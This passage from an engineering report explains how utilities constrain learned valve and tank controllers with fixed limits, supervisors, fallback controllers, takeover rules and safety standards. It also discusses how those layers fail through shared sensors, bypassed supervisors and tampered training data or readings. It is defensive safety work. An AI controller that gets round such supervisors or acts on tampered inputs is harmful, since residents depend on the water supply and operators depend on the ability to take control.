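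A tree would do the same to a valve. Suppose the valve must be 55% open to hold the pressure at 40 metres, but the tree has only two commands, 60% when the pressure is below 40 metres and 50% otherwise, so the valve can never rest at 55%. If the pressure responds within the 10 seconds between decisions, the valve moves 10 percentage points each time. That adds up to the equivalent of 864 full openings or closings a day, compared with 115 for the rippling policy in the previous section.

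More branches make the steps smaller but the tree harder to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that VIPER, a well-known distillation method, produces trees with about 1,000 nodes. Software can check a tree of that size, but few people could follow it. Distillation can also reduce performance, in which case a utility that tested the network would be installing a tree that behaves differently.

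Marton and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the tree itself. Their trees average about 50 nodes and match neural networks on most of the benchmark tasks they tried. In a case study, reading the tree helped them notice that a policy had learned the wrong lesson from its training, which a good score could have hidden. Trees are still hard to train this way because changing a question near the top can redirect every decision below it. A technician's repair near the top would carry the same risk. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models, which do very well on tables of data, face significant limitations in reinforcement learning.

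A tree can also have a formula at the end of each branch, so that the command can vary smoothly. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) applies this to a simulated chemical reactor. The tree, trained on 50 examples to imitate a model-predictive controller, splits the range of concentrations into four parts and uses a different formula for the inlet flow in each. When it controlled the reactor, its accumulated error was 1.9% larger than the original controller's, compared with 89% larger for a tree with straight-line formulas. It also needed less than a thousandth of the original controller's computing time, which could matter on old hardware.

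### Readable does not mean safe

Mitrai's formulas are also a good example of what reading a controller can and can't do. At high concentrations the correct flow is always 75 litres per minute, but the learned formula for the flow, with x as the concentration, is:

71.983 + 1.088eˣ − 0.407x²eˣ + 0.421xe^(1/x)

Within the training range, these terms add up to almost exactly 75. The formula is easy to read, but few people would guess from it that the flow is constant.

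The formula for low concentrations is more worrying, because it also contains e^(1/x), which becomes enormous as x approaches zero. At 0.1, the lowest concentration in the training data, the formula gives a reasonable 55 litres per minute. At 0.05 it gives roughly 60,000. If a broken sensor reported 0.05, the controller would set the flow to the valve's maximum. The formula is dangerous until an engineer checks for this fault, but the engineer could find it in a minute and add a limit. Finding the same fault in a neural network would require testing it at the right input.

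A PID controller can be readable and still be bad, like the one whose operator typed 0.1 instead of 0.01. When a loop performs poorly, changing to a learned controller may not help, because the fault is often outside the controller. The 2002 paper that Siraskar cites found that valves were the main cause of poor performance in 32% of the inefficient controllers surveyed.

If one set of constants doesn't suit all conditions, an engineer can store several and switch between them, such as one set for summer demand at a resort and another for winter. Samad and colleagues report that commercial aircraft still use PID loops of this kind, at least partly because certifying anything newer takes so long.

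Even a well-tuned PID controller can't do some tasks. A basic one uses a single measurement to set a single command. It can't plan ahead, for example by filling a tank tonight because electricity will cost more tomorrow, and two of them on valves that feed the same district can work against each other. A more capable controller doesn't have to be a neural network. Samad and colleagues describe an irrigation system, developed by the University of Melbourne and the company Rubicon Water, that coordinates gates along open channels using control theory and wireless sensors. In lined or heavy clay channels, nearly 90% of the water reaches its destination, compared with a world average of about 50% for gravity-fed irrigation. The soil and the lining probably account for part of that difference.

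Learning can also work through a PID controller. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) describe policies that tune PID constants for new plants, and others that have the PID formula built into the neural network. They expect industrial use to need such hybrids because standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or remove lasting error.

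For the tank in the earlier example, a hybrid of this kind would be easy to check if the learned part proposed a new gain once a week. A few lines of code could reject any gain above 0.026 per second, which would keep the margin at two or more as long as the delay stayed at 30 seconds. The calculation assumes a constant gain, so it no longer applies if the learned part changes the gain every few seconds.

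A policy that commands the valve directly removes that check, so it must bring a larger benefit to be justified. The case for one is strongest where conventional control has already failed, as when the Japanese company ENEOS Materials used a learned controller for a task that PID had not solved. There is much less to gain from using one on a single pressure reducing valve that already holds its setpoint.

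## Supervisors, limits and fallback controllers

A policy that commands a valve directly can make mistakes that testing didn't reveal, so engineers put the protection outside it, usually in layers. Fixed limits restrict how far and how fast the valve can move. A supervisor, a simple program that engineers check separately, predicts whether each command will keep the plant safe. If a command fails the check, a fallback controller takes over. An independent shutdown system with its own sensor and power supply acts if the other layers fail. This protection depends on the layers failing independently, but an earthquake can disable several at once.

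### Limits on position and speed

If a valve normally works between 30 and 70% open, restricting the policy to 20 to 80% prevents it from shutting off the district's water and has almost no effect on ordinary days. During a fire, supplying the hydrants may require opening the valve fully, so operators must be able to lift the limit.

An engineer can calculate a speed limit from the water-hammer formula for gradual closure, rearranged to give the closing time:

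closing time = density × pipe length × water velocity / permitted pressure rise

For the 1,200-metre main in the earlier example, with water moving at 1 metre per second and a permitted rise of 0.2 bar, this gives 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 / 20,000 = 60 seconds. But if almost all the fall in flow happens in the last fifth of the valve's travel, that fifth must take 60 seconds. Full travel then takes 5 minutes, so the limit is 0.33 percentage points per second. Gearing can enforce this limit.

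Neither kind of limit depends on the state of the rest of the plant. An inlet valve can stay within its position and speed limits while the tank it fills runs dry.

### How early the supervisor must act

Suppose that a tank with an area of 40 square metres is losing 0.1 cubic metres per second more than it receives. To restore the inflow, the fallback controller must open the inlet valve, which takes 5 minutes at the speed limit above. The level falls by 0.1 / 40 = 0.0025 metres per second, or 0.75 metres in 5 minutes. The supervisor must therefore act while the level is at least 0.75 metres above the minimum. In general:

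takeover level = minimum level + net outflow × time to restore inflow / tank area

This errs on the safe side by ignoring the water that enters while the valve is opening. But it also assumes a perfect, up-to-date reading. The one-minute filter that earlier removed sloshing from a level signal makes the reading lag behind a falling level, and other delays add to that:

| Reason for the margin | Height |
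|---|---|
| 5 minutes to restore the inflow | 0.75 m |
| 1-minute filter on the level reading | 0.15 m |
| Up to 1 minute between readings | 0.15 m |
| Sensor may read 5 cm too high | 0.05 m |
| Total | 1.10 m |

In a tank 4 metres deep with a minimum level of 1 metre, the fallback controller would take over at 2.1 metres. This leaves the policy 1.9 metres of usable storage instead of 3, so it can save less money by pumping when electricity is cheap. Halving the time needed to restore the inflow would increase the usable storage by almost 0.4 metres.

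The formula should use the largest outflow that could plausibly begin before the valve has opened. Using the present outflow would give the policy more freedom. At night, with a net outflow of 0.02 cubic metres per second, the first row of the table would shrink to 0.15 metres. But if the policy has used that freedom and a fire crew then opens several hydrants, the supervisor will act too late.

### Taking over and handing back

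For this tank, a workable set of rules would be:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Level below 2.1 m, a scheduled reading missing, or no command from the policy | Fallback controller takes over |
| Level above 2.6 m for 30 minutes, with every reading received | Policy may return |
| Third takeover within 24 hours | Fallback controller stays until an engineer approves the policy's return |

The half-metre gap between the takeover and return levels prevents rapid switching. With a single threshold of 2.1 metres, control could switch at every reading. But the gap alone still allows frequent takeovers. If the fallback controller raises the level by 1 millimetre per second and the policy lowers it by 2.5, the level takes 500 seconds to rise through the gap and 200 to fall back, which means more than 120 takeovers a day. The 30-minute wait reduces that number. The limit of three is there because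 a policy that has drained the tank once will probably do it again in the same conditions.

The change of controller should not make the valve jump. Suppose that the valve is 62% open, the level is 1 metre below its setpoint, and the fallback is a PID controller without a derivative term, with a proportional constant of 2 points per metre. The proportional term contributes 2 points, so the accumulated sum must supply the other 60. If the software has left the sum at 40, the controller will command 42% and start closing the inlet just when the tank needs water. The remedy is to keep resetting the sum while the policy is in control:

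sum = measured valve position − proportional constant × error

The fallback controller's first command is then 62%, which matches the valve's measured position at the handover. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The formula uses the measured position because a sticking valve may not have reached the position the policy last commanded.

A fallback controller that starts smoothly can still open the valve too slowly. With the integral constant from the earlier examples, 0.1 percentage points per second for each metre of error, the valve would take more than 6 minutes to go from 62% to fully open. In an emergency takeover, the fallback controller should open the valve at the speed limit, which takes about 2 minutes, and switch to ordinary PID control once the level is rising.

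A neural network may have no sum to reset, so the software has to blend the two commands when the policy returns:

command = (1 − w) × fallback command + w × policy command

If w rises from 0 to 1 over 10 minutes and the two commands are 62% and 80%, the valve moves by only 0.03 percentage points per second. A policy with a memory of recent readings must keep receiving them while it is not controlling the valve. If it also takes the accumulated error as an input, the software should reset that sum before the policy regains control, because the sum can grow large in the meantime.

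### Aalborg's policy supervisor

The Danish researchers who trained the Bjerringbro tank controller have built a supervisor for this kind of system. In one of their simulations without a supervisor, the tank level fell to its minimum during the first 15 days, before the policy improved.

The group introduced the supervisor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021), a conference paper. Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, a doctoral thesis with the same title, developed it further. At each step, the supervisor predicts the next level from a simple model. For a single tank, this amounts to:

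predicted level = present level + time step × (pumped inflow − average demand) / tank area

If the predicted level is within the limits, the pumps receive the policy's command. Otherwise the supervisor looks for the command with the lowest estimated cost among those that keep the predicted level within the limits.

According to the 2021 paper, the model doesn't need accurate dimensions. That is reasonable for short steps, because each new reading corrects the last prediction. If an engineer overestimates the area of the 40-square-metre tank by 20%, the predicted fall is wrong by only 2.5 centimetres over one minute, but by 12.5 centimetres over five. Using average demand is riskier, because a tank is most likely to run low when demand is well above average.

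Ledesma's thesis therefore adds a correction that the supervisor learns while the plant runs. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression estimates the simple model's error from recent data, together with the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The supervisor accepts a command only if:

lower limit + K × σ ≤ predicted level ≤ upper limit − K × σ

The engineer chooses K, and a larger value makes the supervisor more cautious. This version also requires a minimum daily turnover of the tank's water so that it doesn't stagnate. When the supervisor has to replace a command, it substitutes one close to the policy's own, which disturbs the learning less.

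Ledesma tested this version on a small laboratory network with one pumping station, one raised tank and two pressure zones. The test began with an arbitrary policy, guesses for the tank's dimensions and the average demand, and random data in the learned correction. For the first three hours the supervisor intervened often because its predictions were so uncertain. By then the correction had nearly settled, and the policy settled after about eight hours. After hour 6 the tank level moved gradually toward its target and stayed within the limits, and the supervisor intervened only to keep the water fresh.

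This is good evidence that a supervisor can compensate for a bad starting policy and a roughly guessed model, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies, partly because of two design choices.

First, the supervisor looks only one step ahead. Ledesma points out that a level can be within the limits when it is already too late to keep it there, but assumes, for simplicity, that the pumps are strong enough to correct any problem in one step. That assumption does not hold for the 40-square-metre tank. With one-minute steps, the supervisor would act when the level was 0.15 metres above the minimum, and the level would fall as much as 0.6 metres below the minimum before the inlet valve had opened.

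The other choice, made to simplify the calculation, is to set K to zero when the uncertainty margin, K × σ, exceeds half the distance between the limits. With limits of 1 and 4 metres, the method applies a margin of 1.4 metres in full but drops a margin of 1.6 metres. The supervisor then has no margin when its model is least reliable. A utility would do better to switch to the fallback controller at that point.

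The thesis also describes a safeguard for the learning itself. When a network runs steadily, the readings hardly vary, and an update based on them can make the policy worse. The software therefore measures how much information each batch of data contains and skips the update if there is too little. In a simulation, learning paused after about five days, when the network began to run steadily, and resumed when demand changed. A utility could avoid the problem by freezing the policy before installation, but the policy would then no longer adapt.

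### Tying the policy to a trusted controller

Aalborg's supervisor keeps the level within limits, but it doesn't check whether the learned policy is riskier than the controller it replaced. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, build that comparison into every decision. Their method, LAOC, needs a trusted controller, which can be the one that a utility has used for years. Software runs the trusted controller on an imaginary tank with the same demand as the real one. Each hour, both tanks receive a risk score, which in a simple version is the square of the difference between the stored volume and its target. LAOC then guarantees that, at every hour of the day:

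total risk of the real tank ≤ (1 + λ) × total risk of the imaginary tank

With λ = 0.5, for example, the learned policy may run up 50% more risk than the trusted controller.

A fixed blend of the two controllers can't guarantee this. If each pump command is weighted 90% to the trusted controller and 10% to the policy, the pumps still carry out a tenth of every mistake the policy makes, and there is no limit to how bad an untested policy's commands can be.

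Just checking the total each hour doesn't work either. Suppose the imaginary tank has a total risk of 100, so the real tank is allowed 150, and the real tank has already reached that limit. The imaginary tank is now on target and adds no risk in the next hour. The real tank is 10 cubic metres below target, so it adds 10² = 100 and breaks the limit, whatever the pumps do now.

LAOC avoids this trap by holding some of the permitted risk in reserve. Let D be the difference in volume between the two tanks, and let a be the imaginary tank's distance from the target. If the real pumps copy the trusted controller from now on, D stays the same, because both tanks gain and lose the same amount of water. The real tank's risk in each hour is then (a + D)², and for any a and D:

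(a + D)² ≤ (1 + λ) × a² + (1 + 1/λ) × D²

This holds because 2aD can never exceed λa² + D²/λ. The first term on the right is the extra risk that the imaginary tank's score permits in that hour. The second is the most by which the real tank can exceed it. With n hours left in the day, a reserve of n × (1 + 1/λ) × D² is therefore enough, and LAOC allows a command only if:

real risk so far + n × (1 + 1/λ) × D² ≤ (1 + λ) × imaginary risk so far

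Here D is the difference that the command would leave at the end of the hour. If the rule holds now, copying the trusted controller will satisfy it in the next hour too, because one hour's share of the reserve covers any excess and the rest remains for later hours. So at least one allowed command exists every hour until the end of the day. The full proof also covers other plants, with a larger reserve where differences grow over time.

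For example, with λ = 0.5, ten hours left, an imaginary risk of 200 and a real risk of 150, the limit is 300, which leaves 150 for the reserve. Each unit of D² needs a reserve of 10 × 3 = 30, so the tanks may differ by at most √(150 / 30), or about 2.2 cubic metres. The software can check this without forecasting demand, since demand affects both tanks equally and cancels out. If the policy's command would create a larger difference, the software uses the nearest allowed command, or mixes in more of the trusted controller's command until the rule holds.

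Yang and colleagues tested LAOC in a case study of 75-metre-high buildings with 80 cubic metres of rooftop storage and a target of keeping it half full. The controller chose how much to pump each hour, using data on demand, electricity prices and the carbon emissions of the power supply. They report significantly lower emissions and costs than with traditional controllers that focus on water level, while the risk stayed within its limit, a protection that a purely learned controller lacked. However, the savings are small compared with what a building could lose in a fire with an empty tank, since filling the entire storage takes about 22 kilowatt-hours by the study's figures.

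A second theorem limits the average performance loss caused by the protection. The loss depends on how much the two controllers disagree, and it shrinks as λ grows. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 more than triples the disagreement that the bound allows with no added loss, so utilities with a good learned policy will be tempted to choose a large value.

The guarantee also covers only the total risk over the day, not the risk in each hour. If the trusted controller is off target by 4 cubic metres in all 24 hours, its total risk is 384 and the real tank's may reach 576. A tank that was on target all day except for one hour when it was 24 cubic metres short would still be within that limit, so a utility needs a separate minimum level. If the trusted controller held the target perfectly, its risk would be zero and the learned policy would have no freedom.

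The proof also depends on assumptions that a damaged network might not meet. The risk must increase smoothly, which rules out a sudden jump, such as when the water falls low enough for pumps to draw in air. The trusted controller's command must also have the same effect on the real and imaginary tanks, which fails if the real inlet valve sticks and only the imaginary tank fills. And if the trusted controller handles earthquakes badly, LAOC guarantees only that the learned policy will not be much worse.

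### How one earthquake can defeat several layers

If a burst main raises the net outflow from the 40-square-metre tank to 0.3 cubic metres per second, the level falls by 2.25 metres in 5 minutes, three times as far as the supervisor's calculation allows. A margin large enough to cover this would leave the policy almost no storage to use, so the utility needs a separate rule for closing the outlet. That rule brings the difficulties with false trips and firefighting described earlier.

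Models also become inaccurate more gradually. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial plants. Drift can lead to a bypass if it causes needless takeovers every night and somebody eventually switches the supervisor off. Learning a correction from recent data helps with drift in the plant, but if the level sensor has drifted, the correction will fit the wrong readings.

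Switching to the fallback controller late can do as much damage as using a wrong model. The water level in this tank falls 0.15 metres for each minute of delay, so it falls 0.45 metres if a supervisor in a central office has to wait three minutes for a congested radio link. Running the supervisor and the fallback controller on the field computer beside the tank is safer because they don't need the link there.

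The most serious weakness is a sensor that the policy and the supervisor share. If shaking blocks the tube to the level sensor and the reading freezes at 3 metres, both will treat the tank as having plenty of water while the real level falls. At the outflow in the tank example, it reaches the 1-metre minimum in just over 13 minutes. LAOC would fail in the same way because it calculates the real tank's risk from the same reading. A PID fallback controller would be no better if an operator switched to it.

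Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second sensor helps, but by how much depends on what the two sensors have in common. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of failing in a strong earthquake. In a standard simplified model, a fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause that disables both, and the rest are independent:

chance that both fail = β × 0.1 + ((1 − β) × 0.1)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both sensors fail |
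|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

Two identical sensors on the same pipe that share a cable and battery may be close to the bottom of the table. A pressure sensor at the base of the tank and a float switch near the minimum level, each with its own power supply, should be closer to the top. Sloshing can still affect both, so the float switch needs a delay too.

The supervisor can also check the level reading against the flow meters. If the meters show a net outflow of 0.1 cubic metres per second for 100 seconds, the level should have fallen by 25 centimetres. If the reading hasn't changed, it is probably frozen, and the supervisor can stop relying on it well before the tank is empty. The fallback controller must then work without a level reading, for instance by opening the inlet to a fixed position that roughly matches normal demand, with an overflow pipe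 for any excess.

The independent shutdown system must be separate from the main control system at every point, including the equipment it operates. A float switch that commands the same inlet valve through the same field computer adds little protection, because a stuck valve or failed computer disables it too. It is better to wire the switch directly to a second inlet valve with its own spring or battery. Stopping everything isn't necessarily safe for a tank that feeds hydrants, so "shutdown" here may mean opening an inlet or stopping one pump. Safety standards set the formal rules for how separate such systems must be.

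An unneeded takeover by the fallback controller usually does much less harm than a false shutdown, because the town still has water and the system only runs less efficiently. A utility can therefore set the supervisor to switch to the fallback early and reserve the shutdown system for stronger evidence of danger.

### Can staff run the plant by hand?

The last fallback in many emergency plans is to have a person operate the valves by hand, but a widely repeated figure suggests that few plants could rely on this for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, describes a report in which an industry coalition tells policymakers that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

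The figure comes from the ninth annual survey of industrial control security by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training. SANS (2026) presented the results on 10 November. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, the survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central control system:

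| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Don't know | 40% |

The remaining 11% presumably answered that they could not, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of plants would stop. Among those who gave a definite answer, about a quarter considered themselves fully capable and more than half partially capable. The large share who didn't know is arguably more worrying, because a utility can't base its plans on an untested fallback.

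The survey is limited as evidence about water supply after an earthquake because it covers many industries, concerns cyberattacks, and relies on respondents' own estimates. Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors sponsored it, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. An earthquake could make manual work harder than a cyberattack does, since it also blocks roads and damages valves.

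Both accounts contrast the practitioners with senior executives, all of whom expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office computer systems. Hinton points out that the executives answered a different question in a separate, smaller survey, which weakens the comparison. The 15% also does not show a decline since 2023, when SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. That is a much easier test to meet than running fully by hand for two days.

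The survey's most useful findings for a water utility are about testing and exercises. Only 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. In the executives' survey, only 58% of exercise programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to take part, although they would be the ones operating the valves. Among practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two key people, which could easily happen on the night of an earthquake, would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

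Manual operation can take many people. Suppose a utility has 12 tanks that each need a visit every two hours, and each visit takes 20 minutes including travel. One round takes 240 minutes of work, so two crews must be on the road at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that is six crews a day, not counting those needed to repair pipes.

A person also can't replace the automatic fallback controller in the first minutes. If a crew took 30 minutes to reach the tank in the earlier example, the level would fall by 0.0025 × 1,800 = 4.5 metres, and the tank is only 4 metres deep. The fallback controller has to keep the tank supplied until the crew arrives.

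A learned policy can make it harder for a crew to take over manually, even when the policy has worked as intended. If it let the tanks run low overnight to avoid expensive electricity, the crew starts with less water and less time than under the old controller. A utility can find out how much this matters by switching off the policy and the central control system on a quiet day, at a time the crews didn't choose, and timing how long they take to bring every tank under manual control.

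## What safety standards, government guidance and law require

How much independent protection a tank or valve needs depends on what could go wrong, how often, and how badly. Engineers work this out in a hazard analysis, ideally before anyone chooses a controller.

### From hazard to safety function

In a typical hazard analysis, engineers and operators go through the plant part by part, asking what would happen if a level were too low, a flow too high or a valve stuck. They record the cause, the harm and the existing protection. When a neural network controls the valve, the causes are hard to list completely because nobody can write down all the network's possible mistakes. The cautious assumption is that the network may command any valve position at any time, and that only the hardware limits how fast the valve moves.

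The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It ranks safer design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by protective devices and then information for users. To reduce the risk of water hammer, a utility should therefore consider gearing that slows the valve before it buys a device that detects surges.

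Where the design can't remove a hazard, engineers add a safety instrumented system, which consists of a sensor, logic and a device that acts, such as a valve. The float switch in the previous section, wired to its own inlet valve, is a simple example. Operators often notice when the everyday control system fails because it adjusts the plant continuously, but a safety instrumented system may go years without having to act and can fail unnoticed during that time.

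IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It divides the required reliability of a safety function into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. One scale applies to functions needed at most once a year, and another to functions needed more often or continuously:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Average time between dangerous failures, in continuous use |
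|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The standard gives the continuous scale in failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ at the weak end of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the strong end of SIL 4.

An earthquake valve belongs on the first scale. Because its failures are hidden, its reliability depends on how often staff test it. A failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before anyone finds it:

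average chance of failing when needed = failure rate × time between tests / 2

If the valve fails once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1%, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If they test it every ten years, the chance is 10%, which barely reaches SIL 1. In the 1995 earthquake, 3 of Kobe's 21 valves (14%) failed, which is worse than SIL 1 allows, although one earthquake is a small sample.

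The failure probability must cover the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the motion sensor has a 1% chance of failing, the relay 0.1% and the valve 4%, the total is about 5%. Even a perfect sensor would leave the total above 4%, so exercising the valve more often would help more than improving the sensor.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the standard requires a disciplined design process to prevent systematic failures. These come from mistakes in the design, and only a change to the design or to how people make or operate the equipment removes them. A bad response learned in training is a systematic failure. It will recur whenever the same inputs do, and installing a second copy of the network gives no protection against it, because both copies will make the same mistake.

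### Why a good controller earns little credit

IEC 61511 applies these ideas to process plants such as refineries and chemical works, and a water utility can use it too. Under this standard, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, unless they build and manage it as a safety system. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is:

8,760 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years

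That is also where SIL 1 begins on the continuous scale. Anyone who claims a better figure is in effect calling the controller a safety system, and has to meet the requirements for one.

Suppose that a failed controller lets a tank run dry, and that there is a 1 in 50 chance of a fire that needs the water before staff refill it. With the best failure rate the standard allows, the tank is empty during a fire 0.088 × 0.02 = 0.00175 times a year, or once in 570 years. If the utility will accept this only once in 10,000 years, the independent protection may fail at most this often when needed:

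0.0001 / 0.00175 = 0.057, or about 1 time in 17

This calls for a SIL 1 function. Suppose the supplier of a learned controller claims, based on simulations, that it fails only once in 1,000 years. By the same calculation, the tank would be empty during a fire once in 50,000 years. Without the limit in IEC 61511, the utility could then leave out the float switch and the second valve.

A learned controller may therefore run in the everyday control system without a safety integrity level (SIL), but the utility must protect the plant as though the controller were no better than an ordinary one. The limit doesn't show that the controller fails as rarely as once in 11 years, so that claim needs separate evidence. If the controller fails every month, the analysis must use that rate.

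The same standard lets engineers count a supervisor that runs on ordinary control equipment as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most, and only if it is sufficiently independent of whatever caused the problem. In the tank example, a full tenfold reduction would change the frequency from once in 570 years to once in 5,700 years, which still misses the target. A supervisor that shares the policy's level sensor would justify a smaller reduction.

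### What the standards make of AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. Its part on software lists AI in a table of design techniques, as a way of correcting faults. The table makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 to 4. A developer may still use a technique that the standard advises against if the safety plan explains why. The entry predates most of the neural networks that researchers now propose for valves. According to TR 5469, mature safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

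ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469 that January to help developers with this gap. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, which works with the IEC on computing standards. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements. Its most useful part for a water utility is an example scheme that sorts AI by how close it comes to a safety function. The examples on the right apply it to water:

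| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | A network closes a reservoir valve after an earthquake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make its decisions | A network checks the motion sensor for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps choose the trip threshold for a conventional relay |
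| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy controls the inlet valve of a tank that has a separate float switch |
| D | Outside it, and unable to affect it | A demand forecast runs on an isolated office computer |

Level C includes AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, so a learned valve controller may belong there rather than at level D, even if the float switch is separate. Suppose that the float switch and its valve fail 1 in every 100 times they have to act. If they have to act once in ten years under the old controller, they fail once in 1,000 years. If a new policy saves electricity by running the tank so low that they have to act every month, the same switch and valve fail about once in eight years.

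The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing, and nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report appeared. The trained tank controller from Bjerringbro would probably fall into Class I if the utility stopped updating it, because it is one short equation. A deep neural network is more likely to fall into Class II or III, even when the ordinary software that runs it is Class I.

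The scheme accepts a Class III system only at level D, where separation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. If the supervisor and the fixed limits on valve movement reliably stop the policy from causing extra demands on the float switch, a utility could argue that the policy has moved from level C to level D. An assessor would probably want strong evidence, because the policy still operates a valve on the same tank.

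Levels A1 to C also allow training only during development, because continued learning gradually moves the controller away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Level D may include learning in service. The Aalborg controllers kept learning while they ran the pumps, so they would not fit level C. A utility that freezes the policy would have to retrain and retest it from time to time as the valve wears.

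ISO/IEC is preparing a stricter technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft, a fairly early stage, when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Japan's economy ministry, labour ministry and fire agency published guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in industrial plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines derive what the learned component must achieve from what the plant needs from the whole system, and then set requirements for the training data and the model. Most of their example uses involve inspection and diagnosis, such as predicting how thin a pipe has become, but one involves optimising plant operation.

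The Japanese guidelines separate a component's ability to avoid risk from its general performance. For a component that inspects pipes, missing a thin pipe is dangerous, while replacing a sound one mainly wastes money. This distinction is harder to apply to a reservoir valve, because missed and false trips can both be dangerous, so both would need strict targets.

### Advice from nine agencies

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial plants. The other agencies were from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and written for owners of critical infrastructure in general. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

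The agencies advise owners to check whether an established capability meets their needs before trying a more complex one based on AI. One of them, the American intelligence agency NSA (2025), summarised this as integrating AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. The agencies' worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. If a prediction is wrong, the owner may replace a part too early, which is much less harmful than an empty tank.

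The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. How practical this is depends on what the person has to approve. The hotel cooling policy described earlier makes a recommendation every five minutes for each of 104 units:

288 × 104 = 29,952 recommendations a day

Reviewing about 30,000 valve commands a day, at ten seconds each, would take 83 hours, and staff would soon approve everything without proper review. But an operator could easily review a day's schedule of 24 hourly pressure setpoints, or one new PID constant a week. The advice therefore favours policies that choose setpoints over policies that move valves. Where AI changes the control logic directly, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

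Owners should also define when the plant returns to non-AI control, such as when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. The tank's takeover level in the previous section is one such threshold. The agencies advise owners to specify in contracts when operators can switch off AI features, which matters if a supplier builds a learned controller into a valve's electronics.

The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Such models can invent plausible but false information, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A valve needs to close every time a technician shakes its motion sensor at 210 gal, and one successful test cannot show that it will if the system may respond differently the next day. The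 agencies do not apply this advice to every learned model, but they warn that AI in general may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone.

The agencies also recommend comparing a system's false alarms with how often real events occur. This matters for an earthquake detector because, in the earlier example, only about 1 closure in 27 was correct. The agencies add that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

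### Attacks on water systems

In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that regulated water pressure for two townships. Staff switched to manual operation. CISA thought the attackers had probably exploited a weak password and the controller's exposure to the internet. Two months later, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for at least half an hour.

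In April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and left it open for about four hours. The valve released roughly 500 litres per second more than required, or about 7,200 extra cubic metres, which is about seven times the contents of the 1,000-cubic-metre reservoir in the earlier examples. The extra water did no damage because the river could carry far more. Investigators suspected a weak password here too.

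None of these attacks depended on a learned controller, but they are relevant because a learned controller often needs connections that a spring-and-pilot valve does not. It may take in weather forecasts and electricity prices, send data to a supplier for retraining, and receive new versions of the policy. Each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. An attacker could also tamper with the training data, or feed the policy a false tank level so that it opens or closes the valve.

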